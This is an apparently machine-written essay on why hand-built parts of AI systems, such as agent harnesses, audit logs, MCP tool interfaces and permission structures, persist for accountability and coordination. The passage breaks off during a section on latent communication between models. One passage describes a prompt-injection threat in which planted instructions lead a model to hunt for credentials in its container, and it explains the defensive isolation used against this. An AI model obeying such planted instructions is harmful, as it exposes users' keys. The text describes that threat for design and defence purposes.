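# Hand-built parts of AI systems kept for accountability, interfaces and regulation rather than performance

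## The claim and its background in machine learning

AI systems contain both learned components and hand-built structures. A learned component, such as a neural network that turns speech into text, gets its behaviour from training on data or experience. A hand-built structure, such as a message format, a table of rules or a list of the people who may open a file, behaves as people directly specified. Over several decades, learned components have taken over a great deal of work from hand-built structures, mostly because they did it better.

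The claim is that learned parts will not replace all hand-built ones. Even where a learned part would score higher on the task, the argument goes, people will have reason to keep the hand-built one because it lets separately built systems work together, leaves evidence of what happened, gives explanations people can understand, or sets who is allowed to do what.

### The bitter lesson

The contrary expectation, that hand-built parts will eventually disappear, owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

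The main cause is the falling price of computing power. Researchers tend to plan a project as if the supply were constant, in which case the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what experts know. Soon after the project ends, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can make use of it overtake those that can't. Sutton names search (working through very many possibilities) and learning as two methods that can.

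In speech recognition, for example, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that needed much more computation and much less knowledge of phonetics. The statistical entrants won, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate all of natural language processing. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more data and computation.

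Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. Researchers build in knowledge, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach. He says built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which is a large part of why researchers keep making the mistake. He thinks people should build in the methods for discovering things and leave the discoveries to the system. The vision networks he cites as modern successes still use a few ideas that people chose, such as convolution (applying one small filter across an image).

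### Why many engineers expect harness code to be temporary

In 2025 and 2026 software engineers began to apply the lesson to their own code for agents, which are AI models that act in repeated steps by calling tools rather than only answering in text. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone has to write a program, called the harness, that passes the model a task, detects when the output contains a request such as "run this command", runs the command, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes in the harness the standing instructions, the tools and their descriptions, the environment in which commands run, and the logic that controls the loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the popularity of the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of engineering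 articles from early 2026.

Engineers traditionally specify nearly all of this by hand, and much of it exists to compensate for a model's weaknesses. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, concludes that the next generations of models will absorb almost all harness code, and that teams should treat theirs as a "90-day artifact". One of Lee's cases is a research assistant built by the engineer Lance Martin. In 2024 models could not reliably call tools, so Martin fixed the workflow in code: one model call split the request into report sections, parallel workers wrote a section each, and a last step joined them. When models learned to use tools, Martin rebuilt the system around several agents but kept the parallel writing, though the original reason for it had gone, and the reports came out disjointed. The system improved once Martin moved all the writing into a single final step.

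In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, Raykar gives application builders the milder advice to write the workaround if the product needs it today, but to make it easy to remove.

The evidence now includes measurements as well as anecdotes. In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a harness that gives the model a command line, control of its own memory and a meter to read, with a prompt of about 200 words and no prescribed workflow. They compared it with the harnesses that three leading developers supply for their own models. The *Freehand* harness scored higher in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average, at 49% lower cost. With weaker models, the developers' harnesses scored higher.

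A smaller comparison points the same way, though less clearly. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines coding results from the software company Ramp, which ran models both in their developers' harnesses and in a generic one. In the generic harness, Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8. But GPT-6.1 Terra also lost 9.8 and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8, although the two have almost the same score on the general capability index that micjm used. Something besides general capability seems to matter, perhaps how closely a developer trained the model to the developer's own harness. Lee argues that such training explains why developers' own harnesses often do best.

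Some engineers doubt that harnesses will simply shrink. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, agrees that models keep absorbing harness functions, but also cites a benchmark in which one model scored from 52.4 to 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on the harness. The spread alone doesn't show that thicker harnesses did better. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) makes the stronger objection that extra structure mainly helps weak models on short tasks, whereas on complex tasks a good harness gets more out of strong models. If so, engineers would keep writing harnesses as models improved, but for different purposes.

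*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) draws what looks like the most useful distinction, between parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, and parts that encode structure, such as a separation of roles between agents. The former tend to become unnecessary as models improve, while the need for the latter does not obviously depend on how strong the model is. Even Lee, who expects many hand-built parts to disappear, wants a harness in live use to have a short list of permitted tools, narrowly limited credentials, an audit log and a kill switch. None of these is meant to raise a benchmark score. The experiments with generic and thin harnesses compared scores, costs and running times, so they do not show whether these safeguards should be removed.

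### What Anthropic threw away and what it kept

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described both sides of this distinction from its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Engineers nicknamed this behaviour "context anxiety". The usual way to deal with a full window is compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the conversation and the same agent carries on. Anthropic recounts in a post on long-running coding agents that compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the harness had to perform context resets. It cleared the window completely, started a fresh agent, and gave it a structured note about the state of the work and the next steps. The resets worked, but they added complexity, delay and token use.

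Then came Claude Opus 4.5, which largely lacked the behaviour, and the resets became dead weight.

Removing harness parts was not always this easy. In the coding post, an engineer first cut the harness back radically and could not reproduce its earlier performance. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could stop dividing the work into short sprints, but kept a planning agent because the system built less ambitious applications without it. A separate agent that checked the work was worth using only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

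Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (8 April 2026) starts from the story of the resets and addresses what an engineer should build if any harness will become outdated. Its answer is Managed Agents, a hosted service with three interfaces intended to outlast every implementation, including the current one. The designers fixed the interfaces but left open what runs behind them. This follows the example of operating systems. A program can call `read()` to get data from a file whether the data is on a 1970s disk pack or a modern solid-state drive, so the call has remained in use as hardware has changed.

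The session is a log of everything that has happened in a task. The harness adds events to the end and never rewrites earlier ones. The log is stored outside the model's context window, so when compaction drops something from the window, the full record remains and the harness can fetch any part of it. The harness in this design is just the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls. The sandbox is the environment where Claude runs code and edits files. The harness reaches the sandbox through one call, `execute(name, input)`, which returns a string. It uses the same call for other tools, including those that follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting models to tools.

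In the first version of the service, all three ran in a single container, a self-contained software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. In the new design, if the sandbox fails, Claude gets a tool call error and can request a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new one starts, reads the session log and resumes from the last event.

The separation also cut waiting time. Previously, every session had to wait for its container, even if it never ran any code. Now the model can start as soon as the harness has read the log, and the service sets up a container only when a tool call needs one. Anthropic reports that the time to the first token (the first fragment of the model's response) fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile, the wait exceeded by only the slowest 5% of sessions.

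These figures are good evidence for the design but rather poor evidence for the claim about non-performance reasons (reasons to keep a part that would still hold if a replacement scored better), because a better arrangement of hand-built parts made the service faster and nobody gave up performance to keep them. "Meant to outlast" states an intention, and the support for it comes mainly from the history of operating systems. The interfaces have passed one early test, after only seven months. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced that customers could run the entire service on their own machines while their developers kept using the same core interfaces. This changed the implementation, but the same company made the change.

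One decision in the design was made for a different kind of reason, security. In the single container, code that Claude had written ran next to the credentials for outside services. An attacker who planted instructions in a text that Claude would read (a prompt injection) needed only to get the model to look around its own environment. Anthropic could have issued credentials with very narrow powers, but its engineers objected that this, too, encodes an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited credential, and that such assumptions become outdated. They put the credentials where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. A more capable model makes this barrier more necessary, which reverses the usual reasoning about harnesses. Shaket (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, makes the more general point in *Agent harness engineering* that capabilities move into the model, while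 infrastructure has to enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy.

### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument for keeping a particular hand-built part needs four premises:

1. A learned part would score better on the task.
2. The hand-built part serves a need that the score does not measure.
3. No learned part meets that need as well.
4. The need outweighs the lost performance, even when competitors can gain by dropping the part.

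If all four premises hold, the part stays. If premise 1 is false, the part may well stay on its merits, without a special argument. The Managed Agents interfaces may be in this position. Context resets fail at premise 2. Their only purpose was to make an agent finish its work, so there was no reason to keep them once the model finished without them.

Sutton's essay bears only on premise 1. In each of its examples, people already agreed on what counted as success, such as winning the game or recognising the words, and the question was which method did better. An engineer could accept the whole essay and still keep an audit log without inconsistency. The essay also does not support premises 2 to 4, because it never discusses needs other than performance. It comes closest in the passage on chess, where researchers complained that massive search was not how people played. Sutton treats them as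 bad losers, which seems fair when the only goal is to win, but their complaint would have deserved a better answer if someone had needed to follow the machine's reasons.

To use the lesson against premise 3, a critic must also claim that engineers can turn the neglected need into a score of its own. For example, they can measure how often a system blocks harmful commands and train for that. Most of the disagreement is probably about whether every need of this kind can be measured and trained for.

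An example from Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) shows the premises in tension. An agent can do almost anything through bash, a general command line, and letting models write code to handle their own tool results improves performance. Opus 4.6's score on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could filter those results itself. That favours general tools over special ones, roughly as premise 1 requires. But through bash the harness receives only a string of text, which has the same form whether the command lists a folder or deletes it. Premise 2 therefore looks secure, because a dedicated tool with labelled fields gives the harness something it can block, show to a user for approval, or log in a form that people can search and replay.

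Premise 3 is weaker. Anthropic was already testing a mode in which a second Claude model checks whether each bash command is safe, and expected this to reduce the need for dedicated tools. It advised using the mode only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work, and thought dedicated tools might still be justified for some high-stakes actions.

The post offers no support for premise 4, which is also ambiguous about whose gains and losses count. The firm that keeps a hand-built part bears the loss in performance, while much of the benefit may go to other people, such as a customer with a complaint or an investigator after an accident. A need can therefore outweigh the loss for everyone taken together but not for the firm that decides.

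## What counts as a reason other than performance

A reason for keeping a hand-built part counts as a non-performance reason if it would still hold when a learned part scored higher on the same task. This substitution test separates the parts that matter to the argument from the many that stay in use because they are fast or cheap, or because nobody has got round to removing them.

"Anyone" includes customers, partner firms, courts and the people who receive the decisions. The test addresses only premise 2, that the part serves a need the score does not measure. A part can pass the test and still be worth removing, because the need is too small or because the learned part can meet it too.

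Lee's *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* recommends asking, for each piece of a harness, what would happen if the model became much smarter next quarter. A validator that catches malformed JSON, a common text format for structured data, becomes useless once the model always writes valid JSON. Lee then asks how long the piece would take to remove, and considers it an option if the answer is an hour and a debt if it is a week. These questions work well for finding parts that compensate for a weak model, but they treat difficulty of removal only as a drawback. Sometimes a part is hard to remove because other people reasonably rely on it. A part can also be easy to remove and still worth keeping. It would probably take a bank's engineers only an afternoon to delete the record of who approved each payment, but no improvement in the model would make that a good idea.

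### Speed, rare disasters and habit

Whether a reason counts as performance depends on what the task includes. A payment company might screen transactions with a table of rules that takes a millisecond, because a learned model that catches more fraud takes two seconds. This is a performance reason, since the company needs speed as well as accuracy, but a benchmark that measures only accuracy would make it look like a non-performance one. The reason would disappear if the learned model were just as fast.

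Rare but severe failures are harder to classify. In *Computing and Accountability* (1994), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical safety devices that worked independently of the software, but the designers of the Therac-25 left safety largely to the software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine massively overdosed patients in six known incidents, and three of the patients died. Investigators found that the same software problems had existed in earlier models, where the interlocks had kept them from surfacing. None of this software was learned, but a learned controller could fail in the same way.

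Keeping an interlock to prevent fatal overdoses is a performance reason, because patient safety is part of treatment. This is true even though six failures would barely change an average score over many thousands of treatments. If a replacement never overdosed anyone, this reason would no longer apply.

It is hard to show by testing that a machine's failure rate is very low. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a tester would need around three million clean trials under realistic conditions. An engineer can take an interlock apart and see how it works. So if a regulator or a hospital has to verify the machine's safety and cannot do so by testing, there is a second reason to keep the interlock, which is that inspecting it provides evidence of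 safety.

Habit does not count as a reason, because it explains why a part is still there without giving anyone grounds to insist that it stay. Only habit could have kept Anthropic's context resets in place after Opus 4.5, for example. From the outside, however, habit can look like dependence. An owner can retrain its own staff if they are the only ones used to an old message format, but it cannot make forty other firms change if they send messages in that format.

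### Coordination, evidence, legitimacy and authority

The reasons that pass the test rest on at least four grounds. The simplest is coordination, because other people's systems depend on the format. A hospital's learned system might develop a more compact way to write prescriptions and do very well on a test of its own output. But if the pharmacy can't read the prescriptions, it has grounds to object however good the new notation is.

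Evidence means that other people must be able to check what happened. *Accountability Capture* (2025) says that record-keeping of any form can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to those who are due one. In the first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's engineers could not tell a bug in the harness from a lost network packet or a dead container, because all three looked the same in the event stream. Keeping better records to debug such failures is a performance reason, because a system that never broke would not need them. But a customer who disputes what an agent did with an account needs the record even if the system ran perfectly.

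Legitimacy requires decision-makers to give reasons to the people they have power over. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Good results can justify only what power is used for. Using it in the right way requires, among other things, clear rules that people can know in advance, similar treatment of similar cases, and a chance for someone who gets an adverse decision to see the evidence and reasons and mount a defence. A more accurate learned part improves results but may not improve how power is used.

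This is a serious argument, but its scope is narrower than it may seem. Lazar is writing about high-stakes governing power, such as decisions on bail, welfare or the limits of online speech, and accepts that the standards can be very permissive when little is at stake, so the argument hardly applies to a company's spam filter. Lazar also thinks that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, and that it is often enough if the powerful *can* explain how a decision system works when called on. None of this requires the explanation to come from a hand-built rule.

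In one respect, a fixed rule may even serve people worse. The American Philosophical Association blog's *responsibility and automated decision making draft* (2023) points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is built to receive, so a loan applicant cannot bring up a circumstance that nobody planned for. This limit applies to a table of rules at least as much as to a learned model.

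Authority is about who is entitled to decide. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer system picks them at random and notifies each one directly, in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, none of them can show that they are entitled to order anyone to pick up litter, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them authority. A public list of names, which is a very simple hand-built structure, would help in a way that software for choosing more suitable constables would not.

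Some philosophers reject the distinction between authority and performance. Lazar cites Richard Arneson for the view that the right to exercise power comes from competence alone. If that is correct, authority depends on performance, and the part that decides best has the best claim to decide. Lazar's alternative is that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which lets people remain equals even though some have power over others. But the paper largely assumes this view. Everyday cases seem to me to support the distinction better than political ones. The holder of a bank account may decide how to spend the money even if a model would spend it better, and few people would want the bank's permission system to choose between them by comparing their scores.

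### What accountability means

Evidence, legitimacy and authority all relate to accountability, a word that people use very loosely. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether an official or an organisation is accountable. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

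Publishing information does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. A forum does not have to punish anyone either. The possibility of consequences is enough, and they may be as informal as bad publicity. Bovens sets aside a broader sense, in which calling someone "accountable" praises their willingness to act openly and fairly. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that Bovens later called the narrower sense accountability as a mechanism and the broader one accountability as a virtue.

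Nissenbaum begins with the example of a teacher who demands to know who shot a spitball, and a boy who raises his hand. He may have been aiming at someone else, and his classmates may have egged him on, but he has answered for what he did. People are accountable in this sense when they answer for harm that is their fault. They often have to pay as well, but someone can also have to pay without being at fault. Insurers pay for damage they did not cause, and under strict liability a milk producer must compensate people who fall ill from spoiled milk even if the producer took normal care.

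*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum later wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, combines the two accounts. Those who contributed to a harm through faulty action are candidates for the role of actor, and those who suffered it, or their representatives, belong in the forum.

Software cannot itself be held accountable. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, and *Follow the Norm* (2026) likewise holds that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although users increasingly treat them as if they were. A hand-built part can therefore only help people hold each other to account, and it provides only part of what they need to do so. According to *LAAF* (2026), accountability requires all five of the following: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explanation and implications for the actor. Even a flawless audit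 log does not make a company accountable if no forum ever reads it.

Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that big companies' software is easier to hold accountable than people are, because its problems are easier to spot, the company is easier to pressure and the program is easier to change. The actor held accountable is still a company, so the argument fits with Bovens and Nissenbaum, but it counts against any claim that only hand-built systems can have someone answerable for them.

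Hand-building a part makes it easier to find someone who should answer for it, but does not guarantee that anyone will. Learned parts give developers new excuses. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe any particular misdiagnosis as one of the expected errors. A written rule at least has an author who can be questioned. But the Therac-25 was hand-built throughout, and Nissenbaum uses it to show how responsibility can get lost among designers, programmers, managers and hospital staff.

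### The objection that everything has a price

An economist might say that all these reasons are about performance. A firm loses partners if it drops a shared format and loses lawsuits if it drops its logs, and both losses can be counted in the system's score. Nissenbaum gives this view some support by arguing that people who must answer for harms are the most driven to prevent them, which would make accountability a means to more reliable systems.

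The objection is largely right about coordination, because a firm that breaks with its partners bears much of the loss itself. With the other grounds, the loss can fall on other people. If a lender stops recording why it refuses loans, it saves money, but applicants lose their means of proving a mistake. Fewer of them may then sue, so dropping the record could even reduce the lender's legal losses unless the law penalises a missing record. A fine would give the lender a financial reason to keep the record, but the legislature would have had some other reason for imposing it.

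Payment also doesn't supply an explanation, since an insurer can settle a claim without anyone telling the victim what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook much of what is valuable about responsibility, including answerability. *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the algorithmic city, goes further and denies that cost-benefit analysis alone can ever justify governing power. Even if that claim goes too far, the lender's case counts against the economist.

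### When an owner will keep the part

A simple condition describes the owner's choice. The owner keeps the hand-built part as long as

*g* < *c* + *l* + *a*

where, for each year:

- *g* is the gain from replacing the part;
- *c* is the cost to the owner of breaking with partners;
- *l* is the expected legal loss that replacement would add;
- *a* is the value the owner puts on being answerable.

The gain *g* should include the effects of speed and rare disasters, since those are part of performance. It may be close to zero where a readable rule predicts as well as a learned model, and it can grow when rivals drop their own version of the part. A one-off cost of leaving partners has to be spread over the years the change will last. The terms *l* and *a* follow Bovens's two senses of accountability, with *l* reflecting the consequences that others can impose and *a* reflecting the owner's willingness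 to answer without being forced.

Suppose replacing the part would gain a firm $1.8 million a year and cost it $0.5 million in lost partners. It would also add a 5% yearly chance of a $30 million legal loss, which makes *l* $1.5 million. The firm places no value on being answerable. The right-hand side is then $2.0 million, more than the gain, so the firm keeps the part. If the gain rises to $2.5 million, the firm replaces it.

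| Case (millions of dollars a year) | *g* | *c* | *l* | *a* | *c* + *l* + *a* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | Keep |
| Larger gain | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | Replace |
| Larger gain, owner values answerability | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | Keep |

The decision is sensitive to numbers that firms can only guess. In the starting case, the firm would replace the part if it estimated the added chance of the legal loss at 4% instead of 5%, because *l* would fall to 1.2 million and the total to 1.7 million. A company with only 10 million dollars to lose would also replace the part, even at the lower gain, because it cannot lose 30 million. Its *l* is 0.5 million and its total is 1.0 million. Insurance has a similar effect if the premium is the same whether or not the firm keeps the part.

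The condition leaves out harm to other people that the owner doesn't pay for. In the case with the larger gain and no value on answerability, the firm comes out 0.5 million dollars a year ahead by replacing the part. Suppose the change does 2.7 million dollars of expected harm a year to outsiders, who recover 1.5 million of it through the courts and are left 1.2 million worse off. The firm and the outsiders together lose 0.7 million a year, but the firm still has a financial reason to replace the part.

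## Tool interfaces and agent protocols

An agent depends on coordination whenever it uses someone else's software. An agent that books a trip may need an airline's flight search, a bank's payment service and a customer's calendar. Developers once wrote separate code to connect each application to each service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers of applications and services could use one shared format instead.

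### One tool call under MCP

An MCP *server* is a program that provides tools, and an MCP *client* is the part of the harness that connects to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a flight from Oslo to Lisbon, and an airline might run a server with a search tool.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies its inputs and their types in machine-readable form. chrlschn.dev's *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* reprints an example from MCP's own site, a tool called `searchFlights` that requires an origin, a destination and a date. The origin and destination can be any text, but the date must be in a date format.

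The harness puts this description into the model's context. The model picks the tool and fills in the fields, and the client sends a request. Without its version numbers and identifiers, the request looks like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "searchFlights",
            "arguments": {"origin": "Oslo",
                          "destination": "Lisbon",
                          "date": "2026-12-18"}}}
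```

If the airline needs to know who is asking, the user first logs in through an authorization server, which checks identities and issues digital passes with limited permissions. The client attaches the pass to the request, so the model never has to handle it. The airline's server checks the pass, runs the search and returns the flights, and the harness adds them to the model's context.

Some tool calls require a decision from the user before they can finish. For example, a file tool about to delete three files can return a question instead of a result. The client shows the question to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. A server may send such a question only while handling a request, so every question traces back to something the user or the agent started.

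Almost everything in this exchange is hand-built. People chose the field names, the types, the login procedure and the rule about questions. Training affects only which tool the model calls and what it puts in the fields.

### The July 2026 specification

The maintainers published the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026. Its largest change was to remove sessions. Previously, a client had to start with a handshake, and the server replied with a session number that the client included in every later request. This tied the client to one copy of the server, unless the operator gave all the copies a shared store of sessions. Now each request includes the protocol version and the client's identity, and any copy can answer it. A service that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to pass back as an ordinary argument.

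The new version also tightens authorization. A client must check which authorization server sent a response before acting on it, which blocks an attack that tricks the client into confusing one server with another. The client also must not use one authorization server's credentials at another.

A new deprecation policy requires at least twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it. This matters for the coordination argument because partners can build on a shared format only if they can rely on it. MCP's record is still short. The July version broke existing software, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledged when they released a candidate version in May, though they said they did not intend this to be the norm. Hand-written formats can still change, and so far MCP's stability has been mostly promised rather than demonstrated.

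Its adoption is easier to demonstrate. In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a lower figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, and reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Still, a firm that invented a better format would have to persuade many partners to adopt it.

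### The dispute over command-line tools

By March 2026 many developers had turned against MCP. They preferred to let agents use command-line tools, programs such as `git` and `curl` that people run by typing text commands.

One complaint about MCP is that a harness connected to many servers may load every tool's description into the context before the model has done any work. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, an MCP maintainer, concedes this in *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*, a talk summary from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. With thousands of servers available, a model can spend more tokens on the descriptions than on the problem. By contrast, it needs no description of `git` because it saw many examples in training.

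The other complaint is that MCP calls are hard to combine. On a command line, a model can write one short program that fetches a list, filters it, and returns only the entries it needs. If the model calls tools one at a time, every intermediate result enters its context.

The engineer behind chrlschn.dev, formerly a sceptic of MCP, accepts that familiar command-line tools save tokens but doubts that the saving extends to a company's own tools. The model has never seen those, so it has to read their help text, which contains much the same information as an MCP schema without the structure. The post also distinguishes between local and remote MCP servers, which critics tend to treat as the same. MCP adds little to a simple command-line program when the server runs on the developer's own machine, but a remote server shared across an organisation can hold the secret keys to other services. Each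 developer logs in as themselves, and if one leaves, the company revokes a single credential. The company can also see which tools its agents use and where they fail.

Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, another maintainer, makes a similar case in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). Liguori values MCP as a "control point" that makes it clear that an agent is acting and gives a company somewhere to attach its policies. The maintainers have an interest in promoting the protocol, but they also think command-line tools could work well when a developer is present and supervising.

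The complaints about token use and combining tools concern performance, and better harnesses can address much of them. Cooper describes presenting MCP tools to the model as functions in a programming language, so that it can combine them in code while the calls still follow the protocol. The defenders' reasons about keys, passes and policies would remain even if the command line used fewer tokens. But the dispute is weak evidence about whether hand-built parts will survive, because command-line tools are also hand-built and neither side has proposed a learned replacement.

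### Agents that use the screen

An agent that can operate a screen may not need a tool API. It receives a screenshot and replies with clicks and keystrokes. This lets it use old or closed software that has no API.

Two years ago, screen agents were clearly worse than agents with APIs. In the most careful 2026 comparison, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. Both kinds of agent were given the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting files and the same automatic check of the final result. The screen agents could only click and type, while the command-line agents could only use a prepared set of commands for each application and were not allowed to edit the files directly.

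The reason was gaps in the commands. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. When the researchers added the missing commands, the success rate rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper bound because they used the checks to identify the missing commands. Screen agents instead failed mostly by losing track of a long procedure or not finding the right control.

The best screen agent was also slower, taking 456 seconds per task compared with 188. *OpenComputer* (2026) found the same trade-off on 343 tasks. Screen agents passed 73% to 75% and a command-line agent passed 67%, but the screen agents took two to four times as long. On PowerPoint tasks, however, *PPT-Eval* (2026) found that screen agents performed much worse than an agent that worked through code, although it tested models that are now old.

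The gap between using a screen and using an API seems to be closing with newer models. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model either a screen or a text API for four tasks, such as finding a way through a building and marking objects in a video. The two scored within four points of each other, and the screen did better on two tasks. All four tasks are visual, and Aggarwal and Welleck built the screen software for the agent, so the result may not apply to a cluttered accounting program. Models also may not choose an API when they have one. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong models with access to both a screen and MCP tools used the tools on only 36.3% of tasks.

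If agents work as well through screens as through APIs, performance is a weaker reason to build tool APIs, though they still have an advantage in speed. But the screen is also a hand-built interface, designed for people rather than programs. Zhou and colleagues think the guidance built into its menus, dialogs and default settings is part of why screen agents performed so consistently across different kinds of work.

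When an agent works through the screen instead of structured calls, its actions lose the structure that a third party could check. The effect of a click depends on which window is in front, what the program has selected and whether a notification has just appeared. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends structured calls wherever they are adequate, with the screen as a fallback under the same policies and records. Website owners also lose some control, because an agent using an API has to accept their conditions, while one using the ordinary page can look much like a customer.

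The AI company Perplexity offers an agent that shops on Amazon's site on a user's behalf. Amazon went to court, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from doing so. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the court's reasoning that it is the user who accesses the site. The court also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon tried again, and on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid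 To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

This ruling was on a temporary ban, so the court judged how the hacking claim will probably end but did not decide the case. Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents, but a ruling at this stage can't establish that much. Still, for now an American retailer can't count on hacking law to push agents towards an official API, and would have to make the API more attractive than the web page.

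### Passing internal state between models

When two agents cooperate today, one writes text and the other reads it. Researchers are developing a more radical alternative called *latent communication*, in which one model passes part of its internal state directly to the other, with no readable message.

Most of these designs use the key-value cache. As a language model reads, each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. For each new token, the model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from their values. A sender that communicates in text has to turn the contents of its cache into words one token at a time, and the receiver has to build a new cache from those words. This is slow and may lose information. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 methods, Liu (2026) estimates that a token carries at most 15 to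 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has room for more than 40,000. The larger number measures only storage space, and much of what the state contains may be useless to the receiver.

The simplest design is LatentMAS (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025, *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*). It uses several copies of one model and needs no training. In one arrangement, the copies act as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the others takes the output of its last layer, adjusts it with a fixed matrix to resemble a normal input, and feeds it back in as the next step of its reasoning. After up to 80 such steps, it passes the caches from all its layers to the next agent, which places them in front of its own. Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than with single models or text messages, 70.8%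 to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and answers about four times as fast.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models by training a separate network, called a fuser, between them while leaving both models unchanged. Both models read the same question. For each layer, the fuser combines their caches and computes a correction to the second model's cache, and a learned gate determines whether to apply it. Accuracy was about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the first model wrote its analysis as text, and the process ran 2.5 times as fast on average.

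The fuser is large, and it matches the two caches token by token, so both models have to read the same text. Agents usually divide up work because they have different information. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) addresses both problems. Compressing keys and values together cut the adapter for a pair of small models from 956 megabytes to 13, with slightly better accuracy. For models that have read different texts, a second version condenses the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary.

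Rossi and colleagues tested the adapter on questions that need facts from two paragraphs, giving each model only one of the two. The receiver answered 25.3% of questions exactly right, against 20.5% with the best text messages, and began answering 8.5 times faster. But a receiver given all the paragraphs got only 16.8%. A message can hardly contain more of the evidence than the full text does, so some of the gain probably came from training the adapter on examples from the same question set, which taught it how to answer that sort of question. The models were also tiny, so they were presumably poor at writing the text messages used for comparison.

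### When the message itself helps

In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath, in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether receivers use the caches' contents. They gave the receiver a cache from the wrong question, which should lower accuracy if the content matters. A better score with an extra cache would not prove that the receiver uses its contents, because the cache might help whatever it contains.

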